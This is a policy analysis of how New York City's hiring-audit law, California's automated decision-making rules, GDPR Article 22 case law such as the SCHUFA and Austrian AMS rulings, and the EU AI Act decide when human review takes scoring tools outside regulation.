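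The third situation also gives employers who want to avoid the law a reason to show recruiters the score before they record their own judgement, although this makes it harder for recruiters to judge independently. If recruiters write down their judgement first and the score then changes their minds, the employer has a record of the software overruling a person. Seeing the score first can sway them just as much without leaving such a record.

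Written summaries of applicants may not be covered at all. The rule applies to a "simplified output", meaning a prediction or classification such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. A paragraph describing an applicant's career is probably not a prediction or classification, unless it also rates the applicant or assigns a label such as "strong leader".

### The first months: 18 audit reports from 391 employers

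*Null Compliance* examined what employers published soon after the law took effect. The researchers listed 511 employers, mostly firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates, and selected 391 at random. They trained 155 student investigators to search as job seekers would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

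The study found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both. The sample leans towards professional jobs. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The researchers explain that the roughly 95 per cent of these employers without a published audit were not necessarily all breaking the law. An employer might not use a covered tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have chosen not to publish its audit. It might have sent its notices by email or post, or put the documents somewhere on its website where the students didn't find them. Only some of these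 employers would be breaking the law.

The researchers call this "null compliance". An outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, because whether the law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses its output. Two firms can buy identical software and have different duties because one gives its score more weight. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of them had to publish a report, so the 18 reports can't be used to calculate a compliance rate.

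### Employers' reasons for not publishing

The researchers emailed employers to ask whether they had missed anything, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audit reports, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also describes employers giving up the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Giving up the tools ends the software's influence, whereas an employer that says the law does not apply may have changed nothing.

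Human involvement was another explanation. Some company websites told applicants that the company did not rely solely on automated tools. That statement rules out only the first of the three situations. If a manager reads every application in full but still gives the software's score the most weight, the employer needs an audit. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered.

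Employers also have a legal reason to keep an audit private. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, but federal officials have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb for when a difference between groups deserves investigation. A company that publishes a ratio of 0.7 may be giving rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, and a federal discrimination case could cost far more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client not to publish.

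The published figures fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report with two low ratios before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Low ratios could also be rare in the reports because firms with fairer tools were more willing to commission audits.

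The researchers mainly propose tying the law's scope to a tool's purpose, so that it covers any system that reduces job seekers' data to a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. The hotel could then no longer avoid the law by changing its formula. But firms that barely look at the score would also need an audit, and the change would remove an exemption that the researchers accept may encourage employers to rely less on software. Their proposal still seems better suited to a law about bias audits, because an audit tests the tool and its result doesn't depend on how much weight the employer gives the score.

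### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified as publishing audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the department found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones among the same companies. The potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

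These figures are weak evidence about avoidance of the trigger, because all 32 companies had published an audit. An employer that had wrongly decided its tool was outside the law would not have been on the list. The Comptroller's findings about how the department judged coverage are more relevant. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department did not consistently use the technical help available from another city office when deciding whether tools qualified.

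The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that the department received two complaints during the audit period. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

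Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, had already told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said it had not received many complaints and described its approach as "education-first". In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, given how the department had looked for violations.

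The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, closer review of published audits, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

### What changed in 2026

The department has more money and a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), he said its budget for the 2027 fiscal year was about $78.5 million and that it could employ 561 people, though it then had 409. None of the enforcement actions he listed for the Council in May was under Local Law 144; they concerned delivery apps, fast-food schedules, employment agencies and other businesses. Gibson Dunn's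 *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) likewise identified hidden fees, subscriptions and gig work as early priorities.

AI received more attention later in the year. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), which covers an October Council hearing, reports that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decisions among the department's concerns and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. The firm also noted that a new research and analytics division gives the department more capacity for complex investigations.

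The Council has not changed the threshold that triggers the hiring law. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees and keeps the existing definition of a hiring tool. In May, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill that would create an AI oversight office inside the department to receive complaints and recommend enforcement.

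More staff should make it easier to check the audits that employers publish. To find an employer that has wrongly treated its tool as outside the law, staff would need to see the tool's scoring formula and learn how recruiters use the results. The department's promised interviews and demonstrations could provide this information, but only if the department first has a reason to look at that employer.

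## California: rules that stop where human involvement begins

California's privacy rules on automated decisions do not apply when the person who reads a hiring tool's score is qualified and analyses enough of the file, however much weight the employer gives the score. New York's test for hiring tools, by contrast, depends on that weight.

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) adopted the rules in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026 under the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). The duties for automated decision-making technology start on 1 January 2027, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Colorado's new Act takes effect on the same day.

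The duties apply when a business uses ADMT for a "significant decision", California's term for a consequential decision. A guide from the law firm Wyrick Robbins, *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-Making Technology Regulations*, lists five kinds: lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. It also notes that California's privacy statute exempts data covered by a federal financial privacy law, which puts some lending decisions outside the rules whatever the software does. Government bodies and many nonprofits are also outside the statute, so a county benefits office could let software refuse claims by itself without owing anyone a notice under these rules.

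### The three conditions

CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define ADMT as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. A tool substantially replaces it when the business uses the output to decide "without human involvement". A human reviewer counts as involved only if they meet all three of these conditions:

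- They know "how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision".
- They "review and analyze" the output and "any other information that is relevant" to the decision.
- They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A person's signature is therefore not enough to exempt a tool from the rules. The housing clerk who confirms forty refusals without opening the files may understand the scores and have full authority, but analyses nothing besides the scores, so the rules cover the tool. Virginia's vetoed bill, on its more lenient reading, would have exempted the tool.

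The rules also cover software that rejects people before anyone sees their applications. During the drafting, business commenters asked the CPPA to exempt "search term software", which recruiters use to narrow a pool of candidates. The agency refused, explaining in its replies to comments (*FSOR Appendix B*) that the duties would apply if such software made a significant decision without human involvement.

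Commenters also wanted the test to depend on whether a reviewer is equipped to analyse outputs, "rather than mandating review of each individual result". The agency kept its wording, so a landlord whose manager checks one refusal in twenty would probably still be using ADMT for the other nineteen.

### What a business avoids

A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must notify people beforehand. If someone asks, it must also explain how the tool processed their information, what it produced, and how the business used the result. Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025) also lists a right to opt out, but a business need not offer this if it lets people appeal to a human. For certain employment and education decisions, it need not offer either an opt-out or an appeal, provided the tool works as intended and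 does not discriminate.

An earlier draft would also have made businesses notify people after a decision went against them. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that the agency dropped this requirement to simplify compliance. A rejected tenant in California has to remember the original notice and ask for an explanation, whereas Colorado's Act requires the deployer to send an explanation.

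The person who hears an appeal must meet much the same conditions as a reviewer whose involvement takes the tool outside the rules. A landlord can therefore have a qualified manager analyse every application and owe none of these duties. If the manager analyses only the applications of people who appeal, the landlord must notify every applicant and answer requests for explanations.

Even if a qualified reviewer makes the final decision, a business must still write a risk assessment if it uses software to infer things such as an employee's ability or reliability from "systematic observation". For example, a warehouse that uses software to grade its packers from camera footage would need one even if a trained manager decided every promotion.

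### How "facilitate" became "replace"

The agency first proposed a much broader trigger. National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November* reports that the agency's 2023 proposal covered any system that facilitated human decision-making "in whole or in part". The next version, in CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024), covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a decision, meaning a human uses the output as "a key factor", such as a score that a reviewer uses as "a primary factor". The agency formally proposed rules in November 2024 and took comments until February.

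CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the agency was turning a privacy statute into "broad AI regulation". It argued that the statute allowed an opt-out only for significant decisions made without human involvement. In April the agency's board debated the draft and told staff to narrow it and look for ways to cut costs, according to Privacy World's *The Future for California's Latest Generation of Privacy Regulations Is Uncertain* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that he was pleased with that decision.

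The revised text of May 2025 replaced "facilitate" with "replace" and added the three conditions. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports that the board's chair, Jennifer Urban, described the ADMT rules as "cut to the bone". The table applies each version to four ways of using a tool.

| Use of the tool | 2023 | 2024 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
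| Software refuses an applicant and no employee sees the file | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A clerk confirms refusals without opening the files | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A trained manager analyses the whole file but gives the score 60 per cent of the weight | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A trained manager analyses the whole file and gives the score 15 per cent | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |

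The final version treats the last two managers the same, although the score influences one far more than the other. It leaves out uses in which a person does real work on the decision but the software still strongly influences it.

In its statement of reasons, the agency says it wanted to focus "at this time" on a higher-risk use of ADMT, "a use without any human involvement". The final text is broader, covering the clerk as well. The agency also wanted to simplify compliance and bring its definition closer to those of other jurisdictions, and it reserved the right to revisit the subject. When the board adopted the rules, member Alastair Mactaggart reminded colleagues that "nothing is written in stone", according to IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*.

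### What the narrowing saved

The agency estimated that the revision cut the cost of the ADMT rules by 83 per cent. It now expects 5,233 firms to have to comply. That is 10 per cent of the 52,326 businesses counted in CPPA's *Economic Impact Statement* as affected by the whole package, which also covers cybersecurity audits and risk assessments.

These figures do not show how many firms fell out of scope because of the human-involvement test. The same revision limited the ADMT duties to significant decisions, which removed uses such as profiling people for advertising. It also struck insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from the list of significant decisions and lightened several duties. The agency estimated the 10 per cent from its "knowledge and expertise", without surveying how firms use their tools.

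An assessment published by the business group CalChamber (2024) called the official cost estimates for the earlier draft "seriously understated", partly because they left out companies from other states that sell to Californians. Even after the cuts, CalChamber said the rules would cause "significant harm" to the state's economy.

### Whether two minutes per file is enough

The regulations set no minimum time for a review. Critics asked the agency to require that reviewers have sufficient "authority, resources, and time". The agency declined, saying that analysing an output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources". This reply is the agency's published interpretation, though not part of the regulations, and a business that gives its reviewers too little time would struggle to claim it had no warning.

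Whether two minutes is enough therefore depends on the file. A recruiter can read and consider a one-page CV for a warehouse job in that time. A rental application might contain six payslips, two references and an eviction record that may be someone else's, and nobody can analyse all that in two minutes. Formal authority to approve the tenant doesn't make up for this, because a reviewer has to meet all three conditions.

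The landlord could reply that its reviewer does not have to read all the relevant information. Commenters had worried that reviewers might be unable to get through "any other information that is relevant", and the agency answered that a reviewer need not analyse "all" information, but it did not specify how much is enough. A landlord might show its staff the score and the applicant's income and argue that income is other relevant information. That would satisfy a lenient reading of the rule, but it would leave out the eviction record, which the score may reflect inaccurately.

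The knowledge condition is just as open to interpretation. A reviewer who sees only the number 41 may know that it is low but not whether a missing licence or a gap in employment caused it. Critics proposed requiring reviewers to analyse a thorough description, supplied by the developer, of how the tool reaches its decisions. The agency did not add this requirement, so a business can argue that knowing what counts as a low score is enough.

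A signed statement that the reviewer considered the whole file would be poor evidence of analysis. The screening system's log is better, if it records which documents the reviewer opened before deciding and how long each stayed open. Workload is also a useful check, because a reviewer who decided 400 files in an eight-hour day spent an average of at most 72 seconds on each. Written reasons help if they mention facts that the tool did not supply.

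Comparing people with similar scores would show more. If a landlord accepts some applicants who scored 41 and rejects others, with differences in their references noted as the reason, the reviewers are probably using the references. If the landlord refuses every applicant below 50 and accepts every applicant above it, the reviewers may have read the files, but there is no sign that the files affected their decisions.

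### A qualified reviewer can still follow the score

All three conditions describe the reviewer, and none depends on whether the output changed the result. California's test resembles Colorado's Standard 2, where the same is true of most of the rebuttal evidence.

The Denver recruiter who was swayed by a score of 41 could therefore also pass California's test, if trained and given enough time to analyse the CV. The employer would then not have to give the applicant a notice or an explanation under these rules.

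The test can also err in the other direction, by covering a tool that has little influence. A new employee who has never learned what the scores mean might read the whole file, give the score a little weight and usually decide based on the references. That employee doesn't meet the knowledge condition, so the rules probably cover the tool, even though the score influences the decision less than the score of 41 influenced the Denver recruiter. A reviewer's authority to overrule a tool also doesn't show how often the reviewer will use it. Researchers have measured how often reviewers overrule tools in bail, sentencing and child welfare cases.

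The agency still had a practical reason to base its test on the reviewer, because before using a tool, a business can check its staff's training and authority much more easily than how much the tool will influence them.

### Real review and nominal review

The exemption also gives businesses a reason to employ competent reviewers. An applicant may well prefer having a trained person read the application carefully to getting a notice and a right to ask questions afterwards. Whether businesses will provide that careful reading depends partly on what it costs.

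The agency estimates that the ADMT rules will cost $447.7 million over ten years, or about $8,600 a year for each of the 5,233 firms. If a company receives 2,000 applications a year and its reviewers spend two minutes on each, raising that to ten minutes would take another 267 hours, or about $10,700 at an assumed $40 an hour. It would be cheaper to keep the quick reviews and comply with the rules, and cheaper still to keep the quick reviews and claim the exemption. For a company with 200 applications, the extra time would cost about $1,070, far less than complying. These are rough averages, since large firms probably pay more to comply, but they suggest that the incentive to review carefully is weakest where reviewers have the most files.

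Lawyers have already pointed clients to the exemption. National Law Review tells organisations that, with enough human involvement, they can use these technologies and avoid "burdensome compliance activities". The advice is accurate, and a client could follow it by improving its human reviews.

Consumer groups expect many businesses to do less than that. In *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*, Consumer Watchdog warns that companies may argue humans are monitoring decisions when they do so "in name only". Consumer Reports (2025) told the agency that the revised definition "leaves many Californians unprotected". Other critics argued that businesses would avoid the rules the same way they avoid New York's hiring law, by pointing to minimal human involvement. Some said even "glancing" involvement would exempt a tool.

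That last claim is too strong, because a reviewer who only glances at a file does not analyse it. The agency also replied that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage", which is legally correct because a company that wrongly claims the exemption breaks the law. But the company still decides first whether it is exempt, as in Colorado and New York, and the definition does not require it to record how its reviewers meet the conditions.

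### The civil rights rules on employment tools

California's civil rights regulations on automated employment tools apply more broadly, covering software that helps a person make an employment decision as well as software that makes the decision itself. They took effect on 1 October 2025, according to Akin Gump's *New California Regulations Regarding Employer Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

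An employer whose trained recruiters analyse every CV can therefore fall outside the privacy agency's ADMT rules, even though the civil rights rules still apply to its automated scores. Its applicants may not learn that they were scored, because the privacy rules would not require the employer to notify them.

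## European law: credit scores, job-seeker scores and the AI Act's exemption

The European Union's main rule on automated decisions is older than the American laws and appears narrower than most of them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. Taken literally, the rule has the narrowest grade of trigger, and a deployer could avoid it by adding a person to the process.

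Article 22 of the GDPR restricts companies more than the US rules, which mostly require a deployer to send notices, commission audits or offer reviews. It prohibits the decisions it covers unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can usually ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A European company therefore has more to gain from staying outside Article 22, but since December 2023, having a human make the final decision has not always been enough to avoid it.

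### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and bases the score on how that group has behaved in the past. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

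The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer, continue or end a contract.

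The Court split Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness. Software does the whole calculation, so the second condition was easily met. For the third, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank that receives an insufficient score refuses the loan in almost all cases.

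This reasoning changes how a human reviewer can help a deployer. A loan officer who takes part in the bank's refusal may stop it from being "solely" automated if the refusal is the decision. But if the decision is the score, the officer acts after it has been made, and signing the refusal makes no difference. The officer's conduct then matters only for the third condition, because a score that loan officers often depart from has less effect on the applicant. Lawyers therefore have to ask how much a person relied on the score as well as whether a person took part, which brings the European trigger much closer to a main-factor test.

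The Court's strongest argument was that, when one firm produces the score and another decides, a narrow reading would leave the applicant unable to get an explanation from either. SCHUFA knows how it calculated the score but could say that it made no decision. The bank may have made an automated decision, but it generally doesn't have the information needed to explain the score. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and saw "a risk of circumventing Article 22" if scoring counted only as a preparatory act. Treating the score as a decision gives SCHUFA the duty to explain it.

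The judgment did not itself make SCHUFA's scoring unlawful. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether a German statute authorises the scoring. The judges there had already expressed serious doubts about that statute, which regulates how lenders use a score but not how agencies produce one.

### How strongly, and who has to show it

The Court did not define "draws strongly". The phrase was part of the Wiesbaden court's question, so the judges could take it as given. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that they also relied on that court's description of how banks behave. Elsewhere, the judgment refers to a score that plays a "determining role". The proceedings were in German, and the German text uses *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively" than to "strongly". On that reading, the shop manager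 who gives a personality test 60 per cent of the weight is probably within the rule, and the landlord who gives a score 15 per cent is probably outside it. A score that counts for 40 per cent could fall on either side.

The finding that banks refuse "in almost all cases" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a bank's decisions can match the score without being influenced by it. If a bank's loan officers would have refused nearly all the same applicants for low income, the bank could reasonably argue that it draws on income and that the score merely tends to match its decisions.

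Credit agencies have a serious complaint about the test, because it makes their duties depend on how their customers use a score. The same score may be a prohibited decision when one bank uses it and ordinary information when another does. An agency could ask its customers to promise in their contracts that they never rely mainly on the score. That would help applicants if the banks then changed how they decide, but a promise that nobody checks would not.

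In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court made the test harder for applicants to use. The case before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) began when a consumer asked a credit agency to explain its automated scoring. The agency's database showed that a mail-order company had looked up the consumer's score on 14 April 2019. Such companies check scores before they let customers pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score can lead to an automatic refusal. The lower court thought this was enough to meet the test, since the score was generally a decisive factor in the decision that followed.

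The higher court annulled the ruling. It held that a possible effect is not enough to create a right to an explanation. It said the lower court should have established that there was a specific decision about this consumer, that the score had decisively shaped that decision, and what effect the decision had. The judges described this as settled case law.

There is a sensible reason for the rule, since without it an agency would have to explain every score it had ever sold, including those the buyers never acted on. But evidence of how a score was used can be hard to get. The agency can show that the mail-order company looked up the score, but only the company knows how it used it, and the transaction may be years old by the time a court asks. A shopper who received a refusal by email can at least name the date, but one who was never offered "pay by invoice" at the checkout may not know that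 the company made a decision.

The higher court faulted the lower court for missing findings and did not expressly place the burden of proof on the consumer, but its ruling contains nothing like the presumption in Colorado's draft rules. A complainant can reduce the difficulty by naming both firms. The privacy group noyb did this in August 2024 for a person who complained to the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), about both the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier.

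### The Austrian job-seeker score

The SCHUFA reasoning came from a case in which one firm produced the score and another made the decision. In its first important test in Austria, a single public body did both.

From 2016, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a statistical model called AMAS. It used ten kinds of data, including age group, sex, education, health limitations, care duties and the regional labour market, to estimate how likely a job-seeker was to be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. It then placed the job-seeker in a group with high, medium or low prospects. Counsellors were to use the result as a starting point for a conversation with the job-seeker and then decide the group themselves. The AMS planned to make the tool compulsory for counsellors from January 2021.

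A person's group affected what help they could get. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people with medium prospects received intensive support from the full range of services. Those with low prospects could still use 90 to 95 per cent of the measures, but not the expensive specialist training.

In August 2020, the data protection authority banned the tool from the start of 2021 unless the AMS found a proper legal basis for it. The authority accepted that counsellors made the final decision, but only internal guidelines gave them that role, and the authority feared that shorter appointments would lead them to adopt the computed result routinely. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and regarded the score as one source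 of information for the counsellor.

The authority appealed, and the higher court waited for the SCHUFA judgment. Two weeks after it, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) overturned the lower court's ruling. The judges wrote that counsellors' final say could not by itself keep the tool outside Article 22, because the bank in SCHUFA had the final say too. Training and guidelines might show that counsellors did not rely *exclusively* on the score, but the score could still be decisive for the group they chose for a job-seeker. The lower court had not established what else counsellors considered, how much it counted, or how they were meant to use the result, so the judges sent the case back.

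The Austrian judges could have distinguished the two cases, because the CJEU was worried about an applicant caught between a firm that could explain the score and another that had made the decision. A job-seeker dealing with the AMS was never in that position. The Austrian court gave more weight to another part of the reasoning. A score that largely settles the outcome has the same effect on a person whether the human who follows it works for the organisation that produced it or for another one. That seems right if Article 22 exists to protect people from automated judgements, and it also stops a deployer from escaping Article 22 by doing everything in-house.

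On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again, this time after looking at how counsellors were supposed to work. They always interviewed the job-seeker before making an assessment. They were trained to consider factors the model left out, such as motivation, debts and housing. They could see an explanation of each classification, ask a colleague to check whether it was plausible, and correct it. The software could not overwrite their corrections. The AMS also monitored how often counsellors changed the result, so it could step in if some accepted every classification. As PPC Land quotes the ruling, counsellors were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the computed value where their own assessment differed.

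These safeguards are better than just requiring a signature, and several would make it easier for a counsellor to disagree. But they are mostly evidence of what the AMS told its staff to do. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a program's recommendation without using their discretion. The court answered that it saw no indications that counsellors would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions. There is some reason to doubt this, because the tool is used as a starting point, and a counsellor who begins with "low prospects" may anchor on it during the interview.

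Records from a pilot that PPC Land says began at the end of 2018 might have provided better evidence by showing how often counsellors moved people to a different group. But the ban also covered storing the data. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete everything connected with the tool in the autumn of 2020, and that its head, Johannes Kopf, said this destroyed almost all of an innovation worth about €2.5 million.

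The AMS therefore won its case, but the tool no longer existed. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use, but Kopf said the service would not revive it and that today one would probably use AI instead of the old regression calculations. The court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one. For other deployers, the litigation means that giving a human the final say does not by itself take a score outside Article 22, but it may do so if staff have the training, information and instructions to use that power.

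### Symbolic review at Uber

Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, Dutch judges had dealt with a case in which the human review was less convincing. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after concluding that they were committing fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the drivers were notified and lost significant income. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that Uber told them the decision was final and their accounts could not be reactivated.

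Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the software's findings. The first court accepted this, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (in the translation given by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court) and treated the decisions as solely automated. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court also refused to let Uber rely on trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions.

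The Amsterdam court applied Article 22 for a different reason from the CJEU. Like Uber, it treated the closing of the account as the decision, but it found that humans had contributed almost nothing to it. A rejected tenant could use this argument against the housing clerk who never opens the files, but it would fail against a reviewer who reads every file carefully and then follows the score. The CJEU's reasoning in SCHUFA can cover that reviewer, because a careful review does not matter if the score still determines the outcome.

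The two routes also call for different evidence. To show that a review is symbolic, a driver can point to what reviewers did, such as how long they spent on a case or whether they contacted the driver. To show that a company draws strongly on a score, someone has to compare many cases. The company holds most of the evidence either way. Uber failed to persuade the court that its reviewers did real work, while in Austria the authority's suspicion about the counsellors failed for lack of evidence. The outcomes may have differed partly because the drivers had already lost their accounts, whereas the AMS had never made its tool compulsory.

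The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 addresses symbolic review in the statute itself. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and any assessment of that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision is reached by profiling. The housing clerk's click would not count as meaningful involvement. The answer is less clear for a reviewer who works through the file but is swayed by the score, though an applicant could cite the reference to profiling to argue that the involvement was not meaningful. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it allows ministers to do so by regulation. It also relaxes the old prohibition on automated decisions, letting companies make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people and let them contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive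 data such as health records.

### The AI Act's four exemptions

The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead lists high-risk uses in its Annex III, including screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. The Act's duties apply to these tools without anyone first having to prove that they influence decisions. Providers, the Act's word for developers, must manage risks, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers must tell people that they use the system in decisions about them and, in most cases, explain its role on request. The right to an explanation covers decisions a person made with the tool's help, so it can benefit applicants whom Article 22 leaves out.

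Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Colorado's 2026 Act uses almost the same phrase to set when it applies. But in Colorado the attorney general has to show that a tool materially influenced a decision, while under the AI Act the provider has to make the case that its system does not.

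A provider can use the exemption only if its system meets at least one of four conditions. The examples in the middle column come from the Act's preamble.

| Condition | Example in the Act | A use that would strain it |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents or finding duplicate applications | Setting aside "incomplete" applications that staff then never open |
| Improving the result of a finished human activity | Polishing the language of a document someone has drafted | Rewriting an interviewer's lukewarm note so that it reads as a rejection |
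| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a human properly reviews the matter | Checking afterwards whether a teacher departed from their usual grading | Flagging unusual approvals, which managers then reverse automatically |
| A task that prepares for an assessment | Indexing, searching or translating files | Summarising CVs for a recruiter who doesn't read the originals |

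Virginia's vetoed bill contained the first and last of these four conditions in similar words, and the European text can be read just as broadly if meeting one condition is enough. A provider could argue that a tool that truly performs a preparatory task qualifies even if everyone follows its output, because the Act's exemption applies where "any" of the four conditions is fulfilled.

The European Commission rejects that reading in the draft guidelines it published in May 2026. *European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification*, a commentary on the draft, quotes it as saying that the four conditions "must be interpreted narrowly". Providers must also read them together with the requirement that the system should not materially influence the outcome. The CV summary in the table would then lose the exemption if it determines who gets an interview, even though its task comes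 before the assessment. The CJEU used similar reasoning when it refused to treat SCHUFA's score as a preparatory act. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the exemption better, because a preparatory task can determine the outcome, although the literal wording favours providers.

### Profiling, purpose and split systems

These arguments don't matter for most of the tools in the American disputes, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The consultancy Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists this among the limits on the exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation or reliability. Hiring scores, credit scores and estimates of someone's job prospects all fit that definition.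 If the New York hotel that cut its score's weight from 40 to 33 per cent used the same system in Paris, the system would still be high-risk, even with the weight cut to 10 per cent.

The profiling rule removes the incentive to adjust weights, but it gives providers a reason to change the form of the output. A tool that produces a summary instead of a score may not count as profiling, and could then qualify for the exemption. A program that shortens a CV to its dates and job titles arguably does not evaluate the applicant, but it does if it adds "limited leadership experience". A summary that leaves out the applicant's promotion but contains no judgement in any single sentence is harder to classify, because a provider could plausibly say that choosing what to include is editing rather than evaluation.

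Adding a human reviewer does less to avoid the Act's high-risk rules than to avoid California's privacy rules. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission thinks human involvement alone cannot stop a system from being high-risk, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a reviewer doesn't change. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if oversight took them out of the category. Freshfields adds that the kind and degree of human involvement may still support an argument under Article 6(3) that the tool has only a limited or preparatory function.

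The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) confirms that a product's intended purpose plays an important role in its classification. Providers largely control how they describe their products, so they could also have used the stated purpose to avoid high-risk classification. Colorado exempts some general chatbots partly because their developers' policies forbid use in consequential decisions. The European draft is stricter. According to the commentary on it, if a contract forbids using a product to select staff but the sales brochure recommends it for recruitment, the brochure prevails.

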